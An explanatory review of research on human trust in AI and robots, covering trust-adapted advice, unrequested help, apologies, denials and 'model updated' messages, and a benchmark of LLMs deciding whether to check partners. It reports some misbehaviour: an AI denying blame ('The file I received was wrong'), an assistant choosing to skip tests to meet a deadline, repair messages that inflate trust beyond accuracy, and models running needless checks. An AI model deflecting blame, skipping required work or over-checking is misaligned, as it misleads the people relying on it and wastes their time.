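Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, while the others could decide at once. In a separate test, a ten-second wait after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust, but it appeared before the answer, when they had nothing new to think about. The message was also false, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

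Most of these experiments used a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time. The researchers then tried the method with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 people answering science questions. The table again covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
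| Rejected a right answer when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted a wrong answer when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Few workers would rate their trust after every task, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate it from the record of the session. One of their methods starts at 0 and updates after each problem:

new estimate = *r* × (+1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

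A larger *r* gives recent results more weight. Like the beta model, this formula uses only the AI's successes and failures. Its estimates and those from four other methods had correlations of 0.25 to 0.51 with new users' ratings, too weak to identify moments of very low or high trust reliably.

The method has another weakness outside the laboratory, where people often don't learn until much later, if ever, whether the AI was right. The researchers also acknowledge that high trust is justified when the AI is far better than the person at the task. An AI that raises doubts about its answers only with people who trust it withholds those doubts from everyone else, and the researchers recommend telling users that it does this.

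### Information nobody asked for

In the drone teams, volunteering information was associated with better performance. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred AI teammates that volunteered information, but also research in which people did not always trust an AI more or make better decisions when it disclosed more. According to *Precision Proactivity* (2025), people often prefer a moderate amount of unrequested help to none, but too much adds to their mental burden and lowers their trust.

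*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared a programming assistant that waited for requests with two versions that also stepped in unasked. Over 857 exchanges, people spent less time working out what the AI was doing if it had stepped in unasked. They felt more productive but also more disrupted, especially by the version that gave no visible sign of its presence.

The complaints about AI help are mostly about timing. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players objected to an AI helper that commented on their moves in a game. One, who was still placing a piece of track, said, "It interrupts and tries to give advice." Several of them liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers who used AI "thought partners" for a week considered the timing good when the help fitted what they were trying to do at that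 moment.

Average ratings can hide these complaints. *DocuTeam* (2026) describes AI agents that start discussions around a document while people are working on it. Users did not report a significantly higher mental load overall. In interviews, however, people described having more discussions to follow but spending less effort directing them, and some still felt overwhelmed. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot that talked more could gain trust, but the most talkative setting wasn't simply the best, and people's ratings varied more as the robot became more active. A fixed setting for everyone would annoy some people and leave others without help they wanted.

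What the AI communicates also matters. In *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams*, people asked about imaginary teams responded best to an AI that kept them aware of the situation or helped the team remember things. But the communication people prefer may not improve the team's performance. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), the collaboration seemed better when an agent shared its beliefs about its teammates' goals, but the team did not perform better.

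If the developer never mentions the billing module's date format, the assistant could state in one sentence, before changing the code, that it is assuming the month comes first. That might be enough to prompt the developer to supply the missing fact. Clarifying questions can also prompt this, but only if the agent detects that something is missing. An agent that routinely lists its assumptions can reveal a mistaken one without first detecting a problem.

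### Four responses to a mistake

Trust repair is anything an AI or its makers say or do to restore trust after the AI has visibly failed. Researchers borrowed the four most common strategies from studies of how people make up with one another. The examples in the table are invented.

| Strategy | A coding assistant might say | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I swapped the days and months." | The person sees regret and thinks better of the AI |
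| Explanation | "I read the dates as month first." | The person understands the cause |
| Promise | "I'll get the dates right next time." | The person expects better work in future |
| Denial | "The file I received was wrong." | The person blames something else |

Real messages often combine apologies and promises. One message in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) reads, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again."

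Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four strategies with 240 people who each worked with a robot that made mistakes. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), none of the strategies had fully restored how trustworthy people found the robot after three mistakes. Robert compared the result to "three strikes and you're out". *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests, more mildly, that the robot kept failing before trust had time to recover.

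The design of a related experiment with 400 people shows why that matters. In a virtual warehouse, a robot fetched ten boxes and the person checked their serial numbers. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts, which left only one attempt for trust to recover after the last mistake. Because the robot had been wrong three times in ten, people who trusted it as much as they had before its first mistake would have been ignoring what they had seen.

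Esterwood and Robert used this task to test whether trust repair depends on people seeing a mind in the robot. Before the work began, participants rated how capable the robot was of having feelings and of acting on its own intentions. Apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot could feel, and both remained effective after several mistakes among those who believed this strongly. The researchers found no clear link between this belief and how well promises worked. Belief in the robot's intentions made no significant difference to how well any strategy worked.

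This could explain why studies of apologies disagree, since an apology means little to someone who thinks a machine can't regret anything. But the researchers measured the belief that robots can feel without changing it, so people who hold it may simply be more forgiving. They also replaced 296 participants who failed attention checks. Designers could try making robots seem more capable of feeling, but the researchers warn that this may be deceptive and could restore trust in a robot that doesn't deserve it.

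### A mistake or a decision

A teammate can lose someone's trust through a deliberate choice as well as an error. A coding assistant may break the billing page because it misread a date, or because it chose to skip the tests to meet a deadline. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared errors with choices in a military computer game with 44 students. A partner led the way through dangerous ground and warned of explosives. For half the students, the partner was a human soldier. For the rest, it was a four-legged robot controlled by a hidden experimenter.

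Each student played two missions. In both, a bomb exploded harmlessly a few metres ahead. In one mission, the partner then blamed an error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, it said it had deliberately taken the quickest route: "I know this exposed you to danger, but we were losing time." Students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer and colleagues describe as the three grounds of trust.

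| | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error:** ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| **Error:** benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| **Error:** integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice:** ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| **Choice:** benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| **Choice:** integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner explained the explosion as an error, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but when it explained the explosion as a choice, perceived integrity hardly changed and perceived benevolence fell further. Everyone heard an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from the mission continuing without another explosion. The further fall in benevolence can't be explained that way and must have come from what the partner said.

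Students reacted the same way to the human and the robot. This is another result that doesn't fit the idea that people forgive machines less. But the experiment had 22 students in each group and showed them only animated figures on a screen, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Ratings of the partner's ability rose after it admitted that its sensor was too weak, even though nobody had repaired the sensor. The reason is less obvious, but Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting fault may have worked like an apology. Some students also distinguished the partner from its equipment and said that even the robot had acted sensibly on bad data.

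### "The model has been updated"

An AI's mistakes can be excused in a way that a person's can't, by saying that a new version has replaced the one that failed. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested this excuse with 300 people. An AI identified shapes for half of them and animals for the rest. Some items were familiar, such as a cow, so people could see whether the AI was right. Others were obscure animals or made-up shapes, and people had to decide whether to believe the AI.

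The AI was right 80% of the time at first, then 20%, then 80% again. Before its accuracy recovered, four groups each saw one message (an apology, a denial, a promise or news of a model update), and a fifth group saw none. The table, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, shows how much each message changed people's final trust compared with no message, on a seven-point scale.

| | Shapes | Animals |
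|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update did clearly better than silence, a promise or a denial. The apology did clearly better than only the denial, so the evidence that an apology is better than silence is weaker than the paper's ranking suggests. Several participants found the AI's promise insincere, and some who had watched it make obvious mistakes thought its denial was deceptive.

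Pareek and colleagues also found that people judged the AI on obscure items by how it had just done on familiar ones. The odds that they accepted its answer were about 1.6 times as high if it had got the previous familiar item right. A developer who sees a coding assistant make a silly mistake in a simple function may therefore trust it less on a difficult one that they can't judge themselves.

### Owning up to a mistake that keeps happening

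*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. The robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up because its gripper didn't close fully. Sometimes it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it apologised, said that "something might have gone wrong with me" and asked the person to fix any problem. Sometimes it named the fault, apologised and, where necessary, fixed the problem itself.

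The vague and precise responses both led to higher trust than silence when the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, and they worked about equally well. This is encouraging for AI agents, which may detect that a test has failed without being able to identify the cause. Neither response helped after the robot froze, perhaps because it drew attention to a pause that people hadn't seen as a fault. Both responses included an apology, so the experiment doesn't show how much acknowledging the failure helps by itself.

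Some people saw the robot as less intelligent if its second failure was different from the first. According to the paper's summary, repeating the same failure also did less harm to trust, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Average trust fell from 6.7 out of 7 to 5.7 after the robot's first failure, even though the researchers had warned people to expect minor errors. It was about 5.7 after the third failure too. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite research in which the first failure lowered trust the most. This timing fits the idea that people think a machine either works or is broken, but if they thought that, we would expect trust to fall by more than one point.

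Having a robot promise to do better after a mistake is risky. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews research in which trust dropped more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair, and in which apologies, explanations and promises all became less effective as mistakes piled up. Correcting the mistake may work better. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval or did not react.

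In *Who's Sorry Now*, chatbot users generally preferred apologies that explained the error over rote or emotional ones, but they disagreed on the right response to a hallucination. The study didn't test a response without an apology, and the apology people prefer may not change what they do next.

### Should the AI win back trust?

Most of these experiments count higher trust as success, but whether it helps depends on how good the AI is now. Suppose a developer working alone gets 90 of 100 date fixes right, and the coding assistant gets 70. If an apology persuades the developer to accept all the assistant's date fixes, they end up with 20 fewer correct fixes. If the assistant gets 97 of 100 layout fixes right and the developer again gets 90, the same apology leads to seven more correct fixes, but a trust questionnaire would show a successful repair in both cases.

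Trust repair can go too far. The model-update message raised trust above its original level, although the AI's accuracy only returned to where it had started. Accuracy did improve after the message, but if it had stayed at 20%, the most persuasive message would have done the most damage by leading people to trust an AI that was usually wrong.

Apologies are especially poor evidence that anything has changed. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents could apologise to each other after failing to cooperate and hand over points as compensation. An apology was a poor predictor of whether the agent would cooperate in the next round. Compensation often accompanied mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but not with every model. The agents dealt only with one another, but a person reading a polite apology from a language model has the same problem.

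A message about a mistake is most useful when it helps the worker decide what to check. A coding assistant could report that it has added a test for the billing module's date format but hasn't looked at the refund code. The developer might then trust it more with billing and less with refunds, even if a single overall trust rating stayed the same. Kox and colleagues also aim for calibrated trust, and consider it reasonable for trust to fall when a partner malfunctions. If a partner has admitted to putting speed before a worker's safety, the worker can sensibly conclude that it is less benevolent.

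To test whether trust repair improves decisions, researchers would need to include both right and wrong AI answers after the repair message and record which ones people override. Srinivasan and Thomason measured decisions this way, but they studied advice adapted to people's trust rather than apologies.

### When the AI has to rely on someone else

An AI agent also judges how much to trust its partners. If a developer tells it that the dates in a database are in an unusual format, it can accept this, check the database or ask someone else. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven language models on 324 written scenarios. In each one, the model made three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result, offer help or take over.

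The scenarios state how the partner behaves and what each action and mistake costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every stage. For an action *a* after a history *h* of earlier events, the expected cost is:

*Q*(*h*, *a*) = E[cost now] + Σ P(*o*) × *V*(*o*)

Here *o* is an observation the action might produce, P(*o*) is its probability, and *V*(*o*) is the lowest expected cost from then on. The best action has the lowest *Q*. Checking a partner is therefore worthwhile only if the result could change a later decision and save more than the check costs.

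| Model | Correct decisions | Scenarios with all three correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% |

Needless checking was a common mistake. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to check nothing, but Claude Sonnet 5 ran a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. The models ran 108 needless tests in total, and 61 of those would have been worthless even if they had been free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 to test a junior colleague's work when the result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average.

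Some models also responded to evidence in the right direction but went too far. In one scenario, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and to switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Telling models the exact probability that a partner was reliable corrected some errors but introduced others.

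Real colleagues don't have stated error rates and prices, so the benchmark tests reasoning about reliance better than it tests how agents treat people. Needless checks may also do more harm with people than the scenarios account for, since Chu and Huang cite research in which intrusive oversight reduced a partner's effort.

Several models passed up chances to learn about a partner in exchange for small immediate savings. Taking over a task instead of delegating it hides what the partner can do. Similarly, a developer who rewrites all of an assistant's fixes by hand never tries the later ones and so can't tell whether the assistant has improved.
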